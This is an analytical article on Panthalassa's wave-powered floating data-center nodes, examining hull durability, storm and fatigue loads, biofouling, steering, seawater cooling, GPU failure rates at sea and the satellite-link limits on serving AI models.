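CalWave kept a wave machine in the water off San Diego, California, for ten months, until July 2022. The company anchored the 14-by-14-foot machine in water about 75 feet deep. The US Department of Energy's *CalWave Successfully Completes Open-Water Pilot Project* (2023) reports that it survived two extreme storms, needed no repairs or other interventions and remained operational 99 percent of the time. That percentage measures readiness, and a machine can be fully operational on a calm day while generating almost nothing. Panthalassa's simulated 99 percent refers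 to full power for the computers, which is a much harder target.

CalWave's machine dives deeper to escape dangerous waves and can shut itself down. The Swedish company CorPower Ocean says its C4 buoy can tune itself to ordinary waves and detune itself in storms, so that it no longer responds strongly to the biggest waves. Popular Science's *Huge 60-foot-tall buoy uses ocean waves to create clean energy* reports that the C4 spent six months off northern Portugal.

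GeekWire lists CorPower among the wave startups that have attracted more than $100 million. Panthalassa has several times that sum, but CorPower's funding still complicates Bryson Robertson's reading of the May round, which was that Panthalassa is the first wave company with enough money to learn from its mistakes.

### Small faults that ended big projects

In 2007 the Canadian company Finavera deployed its AquaBuOY, one of the designs most similar to the node, near Newport, Oregon. Like the node, it had a float above a long vertical tube and relied on the inertia of the seawater inside. Within two months it took on water, its bilge pump failed and it sank. Finavera later left wave energy for wind.

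The Pelamis, the hinged machine from Scotland, got as far as a commercial wave farm. In 2008 a project installed three of them off Aguçadoura, the Portuguese site where CorPower later tested its buoy. Bearing problems forced them back to port within months. The project's main owner, the Australian investment firm Babcock & Brown, was collapsing in the financial crisis, and the machines never returned to the site. Their developer ran out of money in 2014.

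A bilge pump and some bearings are ordinary parts that a technician on land would have replaced in a day. Panthalassa's funding gives it a better chance of surviving such a fault, and its design has fewer places for one to occur. The company says the lack of structural moving parts will make the nodes durable and cheap to build, according to a Portland Business Journal report that Turoczy quotes.

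### Storms and metal fatigue

Ocean-3 is heading for rough water. Fondriest's *Riding the Renewable Wave* (2025) gives maximum wave heights of more than 60 feet (18 meters) off Oregon. In a regular 18-meter, 14-second wave, surface water moves at about 4 meters per second, more than four times as fast as in a 3-meter, 10-second wave. Drag on a fixed object grows with the square of the water's speed, so it would be about 18 times as great. The motion fades with depth, so the wave pushes harder on the float and upper tube than on the lower end, which bends the hull.

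The node's main defense is a rigid steel shell that floats freely, so it moves with the water in a storm instead of jerking against a mooring line, as a moored float can. Robertson has no doubt that engineers can build a structure to survive. "We built millions of ships that survive the worst ocean conditions," he told Latitude Media. The comparison is good for strength, but ships have crews who pump out leaks and steer around bad weather, and inspectors normally examine the hull below the waterline twice every five years. A node moves at walking pace, too slowly to avoid a storm that can travel at 20 knots or more.

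Panthalassa has not described a storm mode like CalWave's or CorPower's. The air-pressure regulator in its 2024 patent application limits how much water big waves throw into the reservoir, but it doesn't reduce the force of those waves on the steel.

Fatigue is a slower danger, because repeated loads can crack steel even when each is far too small to break it alone. With waves 10 seconds apart, a hull would flex about 16 million times in five years, while Ocean-2 would have met roughly 180,000 waves in its three-week trial. As a rule of thumb for welded steel, doubling the stress in each cycle cuts the number of cycles to failure to about an eighth. If offshore waves stressed the hull only twice as much as those in the strait, five years offshore would do about 700 times as much fatigue damage as the trial did.

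Cracks usually start at welds, where the design has an advantage. TBPN Digest describes a shell of steel plates that curve in only one direction, so standard rollers can bend them and machines can weld them, as manufacturers already do for offshore wind turbine foundations. The offshore wind industry knows a lot about how such welds age. But its foundations are fixed in the seabed, while the node heaves with every wave and its reservoir adds a pulse of pressure to the shell each time.

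### Rust and barnacles

Bare steel in seawater typically loses about a tenth of a millimeter a year, and several times as much in the splash zone, where the steel is constantly wet and exposed to air. Fatigue cracks can also start at rust pits. Panthalassa relies on coatings designed to last at least 15 years. Sheldon-Coulson says they account for a little under a quarter of the cost of a node without batteries.

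A good marine coating could plausibly last fifteen years on a surface that nothing scrapes. A node's coating is exposed to more wear, because tugs tow the node out, debris hits it, and in the patents' designs a fast jet full of bubbles flows through the neck of the tube. A ship's crew can touch up a damaged patch, but nobody will be aboard a node to notice one, so the damage may grow until the node next returns to port.

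Biofouling, the growth of algae, barnacles and other organisms on surfaces in the sea, could harm the node by adding weight, roughening the hull and spoiling the shape of the turbine blades. In the earlier example of a 4-meter tube, a neck with an eighth of the tube's area would be 1.4 meters across. A crust 5 centimeters thick would close off about 14 percent of that opening, although young barnacles find it hard to settle in such fast water. They could settle more easily in the wide part of the tube and in the reservoir, where the water is slower.

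Sheldon-Coulson responds that the node mostly recirculates the same seawater through the turbine and tube, so it doesn't keep drawing in fresh nutrients. But the tube is open at the bottom, and he acknowledges that some mixing occurs. A little mixing is enough to undo much of the benefit. If each wave replaced 1 percent of the water column with outside water, a volume equal to the whole column would enter about every 17 minutes. Panthalassa has not published the actual rate.

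The outside of the hull has no such protection. Gooseneck barnacles commonly colonize drifting objects far from land, though many coastal barnacles never reach mid-ocean. Three weeks in winter is too short to learn much about this growth, since slime forms within days but a heavy crust takes months.

Other developers have built equipment specifically to control fouling. *Turning motion into power*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, describes a small wave device from the company 3newable, whose team also built an ultraviolet lamp to reduce growth on sensitive instruments. Lighting the whole inside of a 50-meter tube would take far more equipment and power than protecting a sensor window with one lamp, though a few lamps around the turbine might be practical.

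### Steering without an engine

An unmoored node drifts unless something propels it. A half-knot current would carry it 12 nautical miles a day, so a node 300 nautical miles offshore could reach the coast in 25 days if the current ran toward shore.

Panthalassa considered electric propellers but chose a hull shape that propels the node instead. As the node rises and falls, a cutout near the bottom pushes water backward, which moves the node forward. The Jerusalem Post likens this cutout to an underwater sail. The node moves whenever there are waves, and Sheldon-Coulson compares it to a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner: "You can't stop it." It has to keep turning to stay in one area, and he says the company has video of its machines doing figure eights at sea.

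There may be more than one version of the mechanism. A patent titled *Wave-powered propulsion shroud* (2026), apparently the company's, describes a vertical half-cylinder that runs from the float to a cuff around the tube. The thrust probably comes from the half-cylinder's shape, which resists flow into its hollow side more than flow against its rounded side. Water in a wave moves forward under the crest and back under the trough, so the two pushes would not cancel and the vessel would move slowly in one direction. A related application with the same title claims more broadly a mechanism that obstructs or redirects wave motion to drive a vessel forward.

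One version of *Inertial hydrodynamic pump and wave engine* suggests using the computers to steer the node. Water leaves the reservoir through a second outlet with its own generator, and a controller steers by changing the electrical load on that generator. A heavier load makes the generator harder to spin, which slows the water and weakens its push on the hull. The load can be a computer or even a light. Ocean-3 may steer differently, since the company has not explained its system in detail.

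Tests outside the company support the general idea of wave propulsion. Ilter et al. (2023), in *A new concept for a wave propelled autonomous surface vehicle*, tested a much smaller kind of craft in waves in a towing tank at the University of Strathclyde. Its speed depended heavily on its natural frequency, the rhythm at which it bobs most readily. A node would presumably also move well in some seas and slowly in others, and have no propulsion in a calm.

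A figure eight shows that a node can turn and cross its own track. The company also needs it to stay in one area, near other nodes, for years despite steady currents and winter gales. Panthalassa has not published a speed, a turning circle or a record of how far its prototypes strayed from their planned positions.

### Getting a node home

When the computers wear out, Sheldon-Coulson expects to have the node return, replace them with the speed of a Formula One pit crew and send it back out. He expects the journey to take a week or two. At 2 knots, a node would cover about 670 nautical miles in two weeks, so his estimate fits a station several hundred miles out. To cover 1,000 nautical miles in that time, it would need to average about 3 knots.

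A node returning to port would still need a tug for the last stretch, because it floats upright with 50 meters or more of steel below the surface, too deep for most harbors. Sheldon-Coulson expects tugs to tow each node out flat for about 50 miles before it flips upright, and the return presumably reverses this. He wants to build factories close to the southern seas because long tows cost too much to use routinely.

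Panthalassa plans for its machines to need no maintenance between visits. The turbine spins on bearings that engineers can design to last 5, 10 or 15 years. The company hired engineers from the aerospace companies Raytheon and Collins Aerospace to work on the power electronics. They use analog circuits with no software and avoid capacitors containing liquid that could evaporate. Sheldon-Coulson says the turbines have passed endurance tests and that the company also tests components in seawater. He says of maintenance-free operation, "it remains to be seen whether we achieve that".

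He also suggests that perhaps one node in a thousand might lose its power electronics and go "dead in the water". To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is that low, the company would need about 3,000 deployments without a failure, and it has named three prototypes so far. Laboratory tests can build up experience with single parts much faster, but a node needs its power electronics, hull, turbine, steering and satellite link to work at the same time. If each of those five systems had a 95 percent chance of lasting five years, and they failed independently, only about 77 percent of nodes would keep all five working that long.

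The worst case for recovery is a node that loses its steering, because the waves keep pushing it along. If its satellite link still works, the company can locate it. A tug would then have to reach the node, and the crew would have to attach a line to a heaving steel float in whatever weather they found there. Towing it back from 1,000 nautical miles out at 5 knots would take more than eight days.

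## Cooling the chips and running servers no one can reach

Panthalassa wants its nodes to go three to five years between visits to port, so the cooling system and the servers have to last that long without a technician. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so Ocean-3's 30 kilowatts would produce about 30 kilowatts of heat inside a steel hull, as much as 20 electric room heaters. The sea can easily absorb that heat, but keeping the servers running is much harder.

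### From the chip to the sea

Panthalassa has published few details of its cooling system, but one of its founders' patents, *Self-powered computing buoy* (Sheldon-Coulson and Moffat, 2020), describes a version without pumps. The computers sit in a cavity inside the hull, either directly against the hull wall or in a liquid that touches it. Their heat passes through the steel into the sea.

Powerful GPUs usually need pumped liquid to cool them. In liquid-cooled servers on land, treated water flows through fine channels in a metal plate on each chip and carries the heat to a heat exchanger. There, the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second stream, which takes it away. On a node, the second stream would be seawater, and the walls would keep the salt away from the electronics. *Oceanic Computing*, an overview of computing at sea, describes a patent filed in 2007 for a floating data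 center that combined this kind of heat exchanger with wave generators.

A stream of seawater carries away heat at a rate of P = ρcQΔT, where P is in watts and ρ and Q are the water's density and flow, as in the turbine formula. The specific heat c is about 3,990 joules, the energy needed to warm a kilogram of seawater by one degree Celsius, and ΔT is the water's rise in temperature. If the water warms by 5 degrees, removing 30 kilowatts takes about 1.5 liters of seawater a second. Ocean-4's 200 kilowatts would take about 10 liters a second, and a full megawatt about 49.

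If all the computers' heat went instead into the 750 liters of water that flow through the turbine each second, that water would warm by only about a hundredth of a degree.

Sheldon-Coulson says the node mostly recirculates its water, which could in principle let heat build up. With no fresh seawater coming in, 30 kilowatts would warm a 500-tonne water column by about 1.3 degrees a day. But if each 10-second wave replaced even 1 percent of the column, the water would settle less than 0.02 degrees above sea temperature.

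Getting the heat through the hull takes more care. The heat flow through a wall is roughly P = UAΔT, where A is the wall's area, ΔT is now the temperature difference across it, and U measures how easily heat passes through. For a steel hull with liquid on both sides, a reasonable assumption for U is 200 watts per square meter per degree. If the coolant is 10 degrees warmer than the sea, removing 30 kilowatts would then take 15 square meters of hull, and a sphere as wide as Ocean-3 has a surface area of about 180 square meters.

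Biofouling would shrink that margin. Five millimeters of slime, which conducts heat about as poorly as still water, would cut heat flow through the wall by about 60 percent. The hull has area to spare, but a compact heat exchanger with narrow seawater channels could clog.

### What "free supercooling" is worth

In its May press release, Panthalassa promised "free supercooling" from the surrounding ocean. In physics, supercooling means chilling a liquid below its freezing point while it stays liquid, which isn't how data centers are cooled. Seawater also can't cool a chip below the temperature of the sea, because heat flows by itself only from warmer to colder objects. A working chip stays well above that temperature. In a 12-degree sea, the coolant might be at 25 degrees and the chip at 60.

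The company can fairly claim that a node needs no chillers, the refrigeration machines that many data centers use, and no fresh water to evaporate. Construction Digital's *US Start-up Raises US$140m for Wave-Powered Data Centres* gives the temperature of seawater at depth as 4 to 8 degrees. In the northeastern Pacific, water that cold is usually a few hundred meters down, and Ocean-3 reaches only about 50 meters, where 10 degrees is more typical. The difference hardly matters for the chips, because newer AI servers can use coolant at 40 degrees or more. Outside air can cool the liquid to that temperature in most climates, so data centers on land increasingly operate without chillers too.

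Engineers measure the overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A perfect site would score 1.0. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* reports an average of 1.09 across the company's large data centers over twelve months, compared with an industry average of 1.56.

Even with no overhead, a node would use only about 8 percent less electricity than Google's sites for the same computing, though about 36 percent less than the industry average. Cooling accounts for only part of the 8 percent, because Google's figure covers all overhead, including losses in power equipment.

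The average is close to an estimate by Li Zhen, a professor at Tsinghua University. Li told China Daily that conventional data centers use about a third of their electricity for cooling and that an undersea one would use about a tenth (*Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center*, 2026).

The node's pumps, power electronics, batteries and satellite link will add overhead. Sheldon-Coulson and Moffat expect a PUE "approaching 1.0", excluding losses from storing power. Seawater cooling has not yet achieved a PUE that low. Microsoft measured 1.07 in a small undersea trial in 2015, and the designers of a new underwater data center near Shanghai aimed for 1.15 or less.

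How much fresh water a node saves also depends on which data centers it is compared with. According to TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, Amazon used 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and Google used 1.15. A gigawatt of computing would consume about 1 billion liters a year at Amazon's rate and 10 billion at Google's. Amazon cools with air 90 percent of the time. Google's low PUE and higher water use reflect the usual tradeoff, in which evaporating water saves electricity, whereas a node would save both water and electricity.

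Panthalassa also says the ocean will lengthen the chips' lives. Cool, steady temperatures do slow many kinds of wear. But if the node shuts down its chips whenever the waves weaken, the chips will heat and cool repeatedly, which strains the solder joints that hold them to their boards.

### Microsoft's two years on the seabed

The best evidence on sealed, unattended servers comes from Microsoft's Project Natick. Its first vessel spent 105 days off California in 2015. The second, a steel cylinder 12.2 meters long and 2.8 meters across, held 864 servers in 12 racks. Microsoft lowered it 117 feet (36 meters) to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands on 1 June 2018 and raised it in July 2020.

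Microsoft filled its experimental underwater data center with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure. Pumps pushed seawater through radiators behind the racks and back out to sea, according to New Atlas' *Microsoft retrieves its experimental underwater data center*. The vessel drew 240 kilowatts from the Orkney grid. When a server failed, the operators left it switched off.

Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that over 25 months and eight days, six of 855 servers failed at sea, compared with eight of 135 in an ordinary data center on land. (Microsoft puts the number of servers at sea at 864.) The failure rates were 0.7 percent and 5.9 percent, the basis for Microsoft's widely repeated figure that servers failed at one-eighth the rate underwater.

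Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap, but with only 14 failures in all, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The land failure rate could plausibly be 3 to 24 times the undersea rate, based on a standard 95 percent confidence interval.

The engineers suspected two main causes. Nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen, and nobody was there to bump the equipment while replacing parts. Data Center Dynamics lists the steady temperature outside the vessel as another possible cause. After the retrieval, Spencer Fowers of the Natick team told Microsoft's news site, "We have to figure out what exactly gives us this benefit." An operator could reproduce the two main conditions on land by filling a sealed room with nitrogen and keeping people out, and Microsoft hoped to apply the findings that way.

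In 2024 Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data centers, confirmed that the company was no longer building them undersea. "My team worked on it, and it worked," she told Data Center Dynamics. Microsoft gave few details about why it stopped, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft waves goodbye to underwater data centers*.

Scale was probably one reason Microsoft ended Project Natick. In 2020 Fowers expected demand to shift toward small data centers near customers, but the AI boom created demand for enormous ones. Matching a 240-megawatt site would take 1,000 Natick vessels, and installing one took a barge, unusually calm seas and a full day. Repairs are another likely reason. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* says technicians already complain about servicing servers in tanks of cooling liquid on land.

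Natick is good evidence that a sealed steel vessel can keep ordinary servers running for two years, but it is much weaker evidence for Panthalassa's plan to run GPUs in a moving hull. The Natick vessel lay still on the seabed and drew power from shore. Fowers said most data centers would consider the Orkney grid unreliable, but it was far steadier than a single wave machine. The servers used an average of about 280 watts each, while one modern AI chip can use 1,000 watts or more.

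### China's underwater data centers

Chinese companies have put the idea to commercial use. Beijing Highlander Digital Technology plans 100 underwater pods in three phases near Lingshui, on the island of Hainan, and had finished the first phase by September 2025, according to *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025). Each cabin lies 35 meters down and holds up to 500 servers in 24 racks, according to MERICS's *China commercializing energy efficient underwater data centers*.

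The full plan calls for 24,000 kilovolt-amperes of capacity, according to China Services Info's *Underwater data center deployed off Hainan coast*. That is at most 24 megawatts, or about 240 kilowatts per pod, almost exactly what Natick used. The site was still far smaller in February 2025, when Highlander's subsidiary HiCloud added an 18-meter module with 400 high-performance servers. HiCloud did not disclose what hardware the module contained, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's underwater data center expanded*, which dates the previous installation to December 2023.

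The newer site is about 10 kilometers off Shanghai's Lingang district, and press reports often overstate its size. Tom's Hardware's *China says world's first offshore wind-powered underwater data center* describes a 24-megawatt facility with nearly 2,000 servers in full commercial operation.

But 24 megawatts is the planned capacity of both phases. The first phase, which began operating in February 2026, has 2.3 megawatts and a single underwater module, according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026). In June, Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) reported that work on the second phase was expected to begin later in the year. The working site had about a tenth of the advertised capacity, though still more than 11 Ocean-4 nodes combined at full power.

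China Daily reports that seawater cooling cuts the Shanghai site's electricity use by 22.8 percent. The site has a PUE of 1.15, so that saving implies a comparison with a land site at about 1.49, close to the industry average. The Shanghai site would use about 5 percent more electricity than one with Google's PUE of 1.09 for the same computing.

Its power supply is also less independent than the name "direct-linked" suggests. Caixin Global reports that the site can draw on an offshore wind farm, the onshore grid and backup diesel generators, and that HiCloud buys the wind power through the state grid.

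The designers put the power equipment on a platform above the water, where technicians can reach it, and only the servers underwater. Caixin Global credits this layout with drastically lower maintenance costs than those of a 2020 pilot. In Hainan, by contrast, a repair may require lifting an entire module to the surface, according to MERICS. Panthalassa is instead putting both its power plant and its servers in a hull hundreds of miles from the nearest technician.

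### How often GPUs fail

Large AI clusters on land have hardware failures every day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78 percent of them caused by hardware. At that rate, an average server would have a hardware interruption about every 18 months.

Other clusters have similar rates. IBM reported that 2 to 5 percent of its hardware failed each month and that the vendor had to repair much of what failed, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models running after hardware failures. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers cut the daily failure rate in a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, or about 3 percent a month. These measures differ, since some count interruptions that a restart can fix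 and others count dead components.

A server with eight high-end GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, so Ocean-3 could run about three such servers, or 24 GPUs, and Ocean-4 could run about 20, or 160 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures in a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a lower failure rate, with up to 56.6 hours between failures for 3,000 GPUs. At those rates per GPU, Ocean-3 would have a failure every three to ten months and Ocean-4 every two to six weeks.

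Such failures disrupt training badly because thousands of GPUs work on one job, and one fault can stop them all. Inference is less vulnerable because if one server on a node fails, the others can keep answering requests, provided the model fits on a single server. But the failed server stays out of service until the node returns to port, whereas on land a technician would replace it.

The table shows the share of servers that would complete a voyage without failing, at several constant monthly failure rates. The middle two rows multiply IBM's range by Natick's ratio of one-eighth.

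| Monthly failure rate | Basis | No failure in 3 years | No failure in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | Natick's servers at sea | 99% | 98% |
| 0.25% | One-eighth of IBM's low figure | 91% | 86% |
| 0.625% | One-eighth of IBM's high figure | 80% | 69% |
| 2% | IBM's low figure | 48% | 30% |
| 5% | IBM's high figure | 16% | 5% |

At IBM's rates, most servers would fail at least once during a five-year voyage. Restarts would revive some, and a server with one dead GPU might still run smaller models on the other seven. At one-eighth of those rates, the losses would be tolerable.

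GPUs probably won't get the full eightfold improvement. Their high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, accounting for 23 percent. This memory sits inside the chip package, where oxygen and technicians' mistakes do little harm. It also seems to be getting less reliable as chips grow more powerful. Memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

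Better cooling may not help much either. Faults in the GPUs' thermal contact material and temperature sensors caused only 0.2 percent of the interruptions in that job. Heat can contribute to other failures, including those in memory, but these clusters already had adequate cooling.

Panthalassa could find and remove many unreliable servers before launch by running every server hard on shore for a few months. The BlueLM engineers found that servers that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so they excluded those servers from large jobs. The company could also install spares and switch them on as other servers fail. In weak summer seas, a node may lack the power to run all its servers, so a few failures would make little difference at those times.

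Shared faults are harder to plan for. In the 32,000-GPU job, a growing number of storage drives failed because of a bug in their firmware, the software built into the drive. A bug like this could disable drives across a fleet within weeks. Engineers could send a fix by satellite, but only to servers that still worked well enough to receive it.

### Motion and vibration

Very little public evidence exists on how years of motion at sea affect GPUs. Walsh said Microsoft had learned about the effects of vibration on servers from Natick, but she gave no figures, and the Natick vessel did not ride the waves.

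The hull's slow rise and fall should do the servers little harm by itself. A hull that follows the waves accelerates by at most about 6 percent of gravity in a 3-meter, 10-second wave and about 18 percent in an 18-meter, 14-second wave. Servers endure sharper jolts during delivery by truck. Trouble is more likely to come from faster shaking, caused by the turbine, water crashing into the reservoir and waves slapping the hull. Over years, this could loosen plugs and wear their contacts. Faults in devices on PCIe, the standard connection between components inside a server, caused 18 percent of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, even though those servers stood still on land.

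Cooling the computers can conflict with protecting them from vibration. One version in the founders' patent mounts the computers rigidly to the hull, which would help heat escape through the wall but would also transmit vibration to the electronics. Rubber mounts would reduce the vibration but block that path for the heat. A pumped coolant loop with flexible hoses would solve both problems, but the pump could stop and the joints could leak.

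Repair at sea may be possible. OPB describes the nodes as covered in ladders and portals, so a technician could presumably climb aboard in calm water. But a ship would have to travel hundreds of miles to reach a node, and Ocean-3 carries only about three servers.

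## What AI work can be done over a satellite link

The earlier estimate of three servers for Ocean-3 assumed that each draws about 10 kilowatts, as the eight-GPU servers of 2023 do. Newer servers do far more computing but draw more power, so a node can run fewer of them. A model normally has to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it, so the node's power supply also limits the size of the models it can offer. The satellite link limits how many questions can reach the model and how many answers can leave.

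### How much computing fits on board

The DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, draws 14.5 kilowatts, and NVIDIA gives its maximum as 15. Two servers running at that maximum would use all of Ocean-3's 30 kilowatts and leave nothing for the antenna, the controls or any cooling pumps, so the operator would have to cap the servers' power slightly. Ocean-4 could run 13 servers, with about 11 kilowatts left over.

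A server with eight of NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin GPUs draws more power, about 24 kilowatts, according to Scan's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8*, a reseller's product page. Ocean-3 could run one of these servers. Ocean-4 could run eight at that power draw, but seven is a safer estimate because NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* allows about 225 kilowatts for a rack of eight servers, or 28 kilowatts each.

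For the largest models, NVIDIA sells whole racks, such as the Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs so that they work as a single machine. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from Supermicro, the server maker that invested in Panthalassa, specifies cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. According to Spheron, a cloud computing company, NVIDIA publishes no power figure for the rack, and the widely repeated range of 190 to 230 kilowatts comes from one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. Ocean-4 could just about run one rack at the low end of that range, but not at the high end.

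| Equipment | Power | GPU memory | Number on 30 kW | Number on 200 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B300 server, 8 GPUs | 14.5 kW | 2.3 TB | 2, with no margin | 13 |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 server, 8 GPUs | About 24 kW | 2.3 TB | 1 | 7 or 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs | About 190 to 230 kW | 20.7 TB | 0 | 0 or 1 |

The 400-kilowatt node that Sheldon-Coulson considers most economical would have room for one such rack. Shayle Kann, who interviewed him for Latitude Media, said it was strange to build a hull 30 meters wide for a single rack. Sheldon-Coulson replied that he wasn't sure the nodes would always carry the densest racks, since that depends on which chips are most economical to run at sea.

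In mid-2025 the company expected each node to run between a few hundred and about 1,000 "GPU equivalents", according to TBPN Digest. A full megawatt would run about 550 GPUs in DGX B300 servers, which draw about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, or about 330 in the Rubin servers. A node could reach 1,000 only with smaller or lower-power chips, which may be why the company counts "equivalents".

Even Ocean-3 could run a very large model, though. Operators commonly store each weight in one byte, so a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte. A single DGX B300 server has 2.3 terabytes of memory according to NVIDIA's technical documentation, or 2.1 according to its product page, so more than half would be left over. The server needs much of that for the key-value cache, its record of each conversation in progress. A model with two trillion weights would leave only 0.3 or 0.1 terabytes for the cache.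 Storing each weight in half a byte would double the size of model that fits, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

Ocean-4 could run 13 copies of a trillion-weight model, one per server, and serve far more customers at once. It could also split a larger model across several servers, because short cables inside the hull can connect them at full speed.

### The journey of a request

A customer's question would travel over the ordinary internet to a gateway on land, a computer that picks a node with a free server. From there it would go to a ground station, up to a satellite and down to the node's antenna. If the node is too far from a ground station for one satellite to reach both, lasers would pass the signal from satellite to satellite. The GPUs would process the whole question at once, then generate the answer one token at a time, and the text would return by the same route.

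Starlink, the SpaceX network that connects the nodes, flies most of its satellites at about 550 kilometers. A radio signal covers that distance in under 2 milliseconds, so sending a request up to a satellite and down again, then returning the reply the same way, adds only about 7 milliseconds. Crossing the ocean can take longer. Light takes 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometers, so a node that far from its ground station would add 67 milliseconds to each exchange. Waiting for a turn to transmit adds further delay.

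Live in the Future, an unsigned technology site, puts Starlink's delay at 25 to 60 milliseconds, which is reasonable for a node off Oregon but too low for most of the Southern Ocean. Sheldon-Coulson told Latitude Media to expect about 100 milliseconds of extra delay, which is realistic for a remote node.

The model takes much longer to write an answer than the satellite link takes to deliver each token. If the model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds, and the link adds a tenth of a second, or 1 percent. The customer notices that delay only before the first word, because the later tokens are already on their way and appear at the normal pace.

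TechRadar warns that satellite delay may not suit every kind of AI work. Spoken conversation is probably the hardest common case, since people usually leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns and would notice an extra 100. Sheldon-Coulson himself rules out instant search results and driving cars. The delay is not a serious problem for written answers.

### How much data the link has to carry

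At 4 bytes per token, a node that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends about 0.3 megabits a second. In 2025, Starlink's service for ships typically delivered 100 to 200 megabits a second down to a vessel and about 10 to 25 up from it. A node's answers have to use the slower upload link, but they would take up only about 1 to 3 percent of its capacity.

The service is also affordable at that rate. In 2025, Starlink's maritime plans cost about $250 a month for 50 gigabytes of priority data and about $2,150 for 2 terabytes. Each extra gigabyte on the larger plans cost roughly $1. A company with thousands of antennas could presumably negotiate a lower price.

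But 10,000 tokens a second may be far too low for modern hardware. A datasheet from the supplier PNY compares NVIDIA servers running Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion weights, on a chart whose scale runs to 10 million tokens a second per megawatt. At the top of that scale, Ocean-4 would produce 2 million tokens a second. Suppliers reach such figures by serving many users at once, so the table uses 2 million as an outer limit and 200,000 as a middle case.

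| Tokens per second | Upload needed | Data per month | Cost at $1 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 Mb/s | 0.1 TB | About $100 |
| 200,000 | 6.4 Mb/s | 2.1 TB | About $2,100 |
| 2 million | 64 Mb/s | 21 TB | About $21,000 |

In the last case, plain text alone would exceed the capacity of a single shipboard antenna. Ordinary software can compress English text to about a third of its size, and the node could carry several antennas.

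Many AI services stream each token separately, with a couple of hundred bytes of labels, which could waste much of this capacity. At 250 bytes per token, 10,000 tokens a second would need 20 megabits a second, about 60 times as much as the text alone. Panthalassa could avoid this by sending only the text from the node and adding the labels on land.

Requests can take up more of the link than answers. Many chat and coding programs resend the entire conversation with each new message. Suppose a coding assistant sends 100,000 tokens each time and gets 500 back. A node generating 10,000 tokens a second would answer 20 requests a second and receive 64 megabits a second, most of it text it had already received. The gateway could send only the new text, but it would then have to route each customer to the same node every time. Otherwise, the new node would have to receive and process the whole conversation.

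### Loading a new model

Sending a one-terabyte model to a node at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours and, at the 2025 prices, would cost around $1,000.

Slow updates seem to be a less serious limit on what the nodes can sell than Live in the Future argues. If a node received four new trillion-weight models a year, the transfers would take up about 1 percent of its time at sea. During a transfer, the node could keep answering questions with the old model, because short text requests use little of the incoming capacity. The drives in a DGX B300 hold about 31 terabytes, so each server could leave port with up to 30 such models.

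For smaller changes, developers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts how a model behaves. A 10-gigabyte adapter would arrive in 13 minutes. Sending a full trillion-weight model separately to each of 1,000 nodes would cost about $1 million at list prices, unless the nodes could pass copies to one another.

### Which jobs suit the link

The jobs best suited to a satellite link need a lot of computing for each byte that crosses it. Reasoning models fit well because they write long working notes before they answer. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of notes and returns a 500-token answer, the node generates 20,500 tokens but sends only about 2 kilobytes. Large batches of translation or summarizing also suit a node, because customers can collect the results hours later and a short break in the connection does no harm.

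Sheldon-Coulson sees a major use in coding agents, models that work on a task for minutes or hours, running programs and correcting their own mistakes. A customer would send a code base to the node, and the agents would work on it there. At 100 megabits a second, a 100-megabyte code base takes 8 seconds to arrive, and the agents can then read it repeatedly without using the link.

Agents that rely on outside tools are less suitable. Each call to a website or a customer's database makes a round trip over the link, so 200 calls made one after another add about 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters in a job that runs for an hour, but it is too long for one that should take 30 seconds. While the agent waits, its conversation still takes up GPU memory, though the GPUs can work for other customers. Web pages also add traffic, since a modern page with its images and scripts is often a couple of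 megabytes. To reduce this, the gateway could fetch the page and send the node only its text.

Panthalassa could also put more of the tools on board. Sheldon-Coulson says tool use often needs ordinary processors (CPUs) more than GPUs, and he expects to offer payloads for such work. An agent could then test its code on board, but it would still need the satellite link for live prices, private databases or anything else that changes on land.

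Long documents are easy to send as text. A million tokens, several thick books' worth, is only 4 megabytes and arrives in a third of a second. A 300-page scan at 200 kilobytes per page is 60 megabytes and takes about 5 seconds, and a node receiving one every second would need 480 megabits a second. Converting scans to text on land would solve this for most documents, but not for those whose layout or pictures matter.

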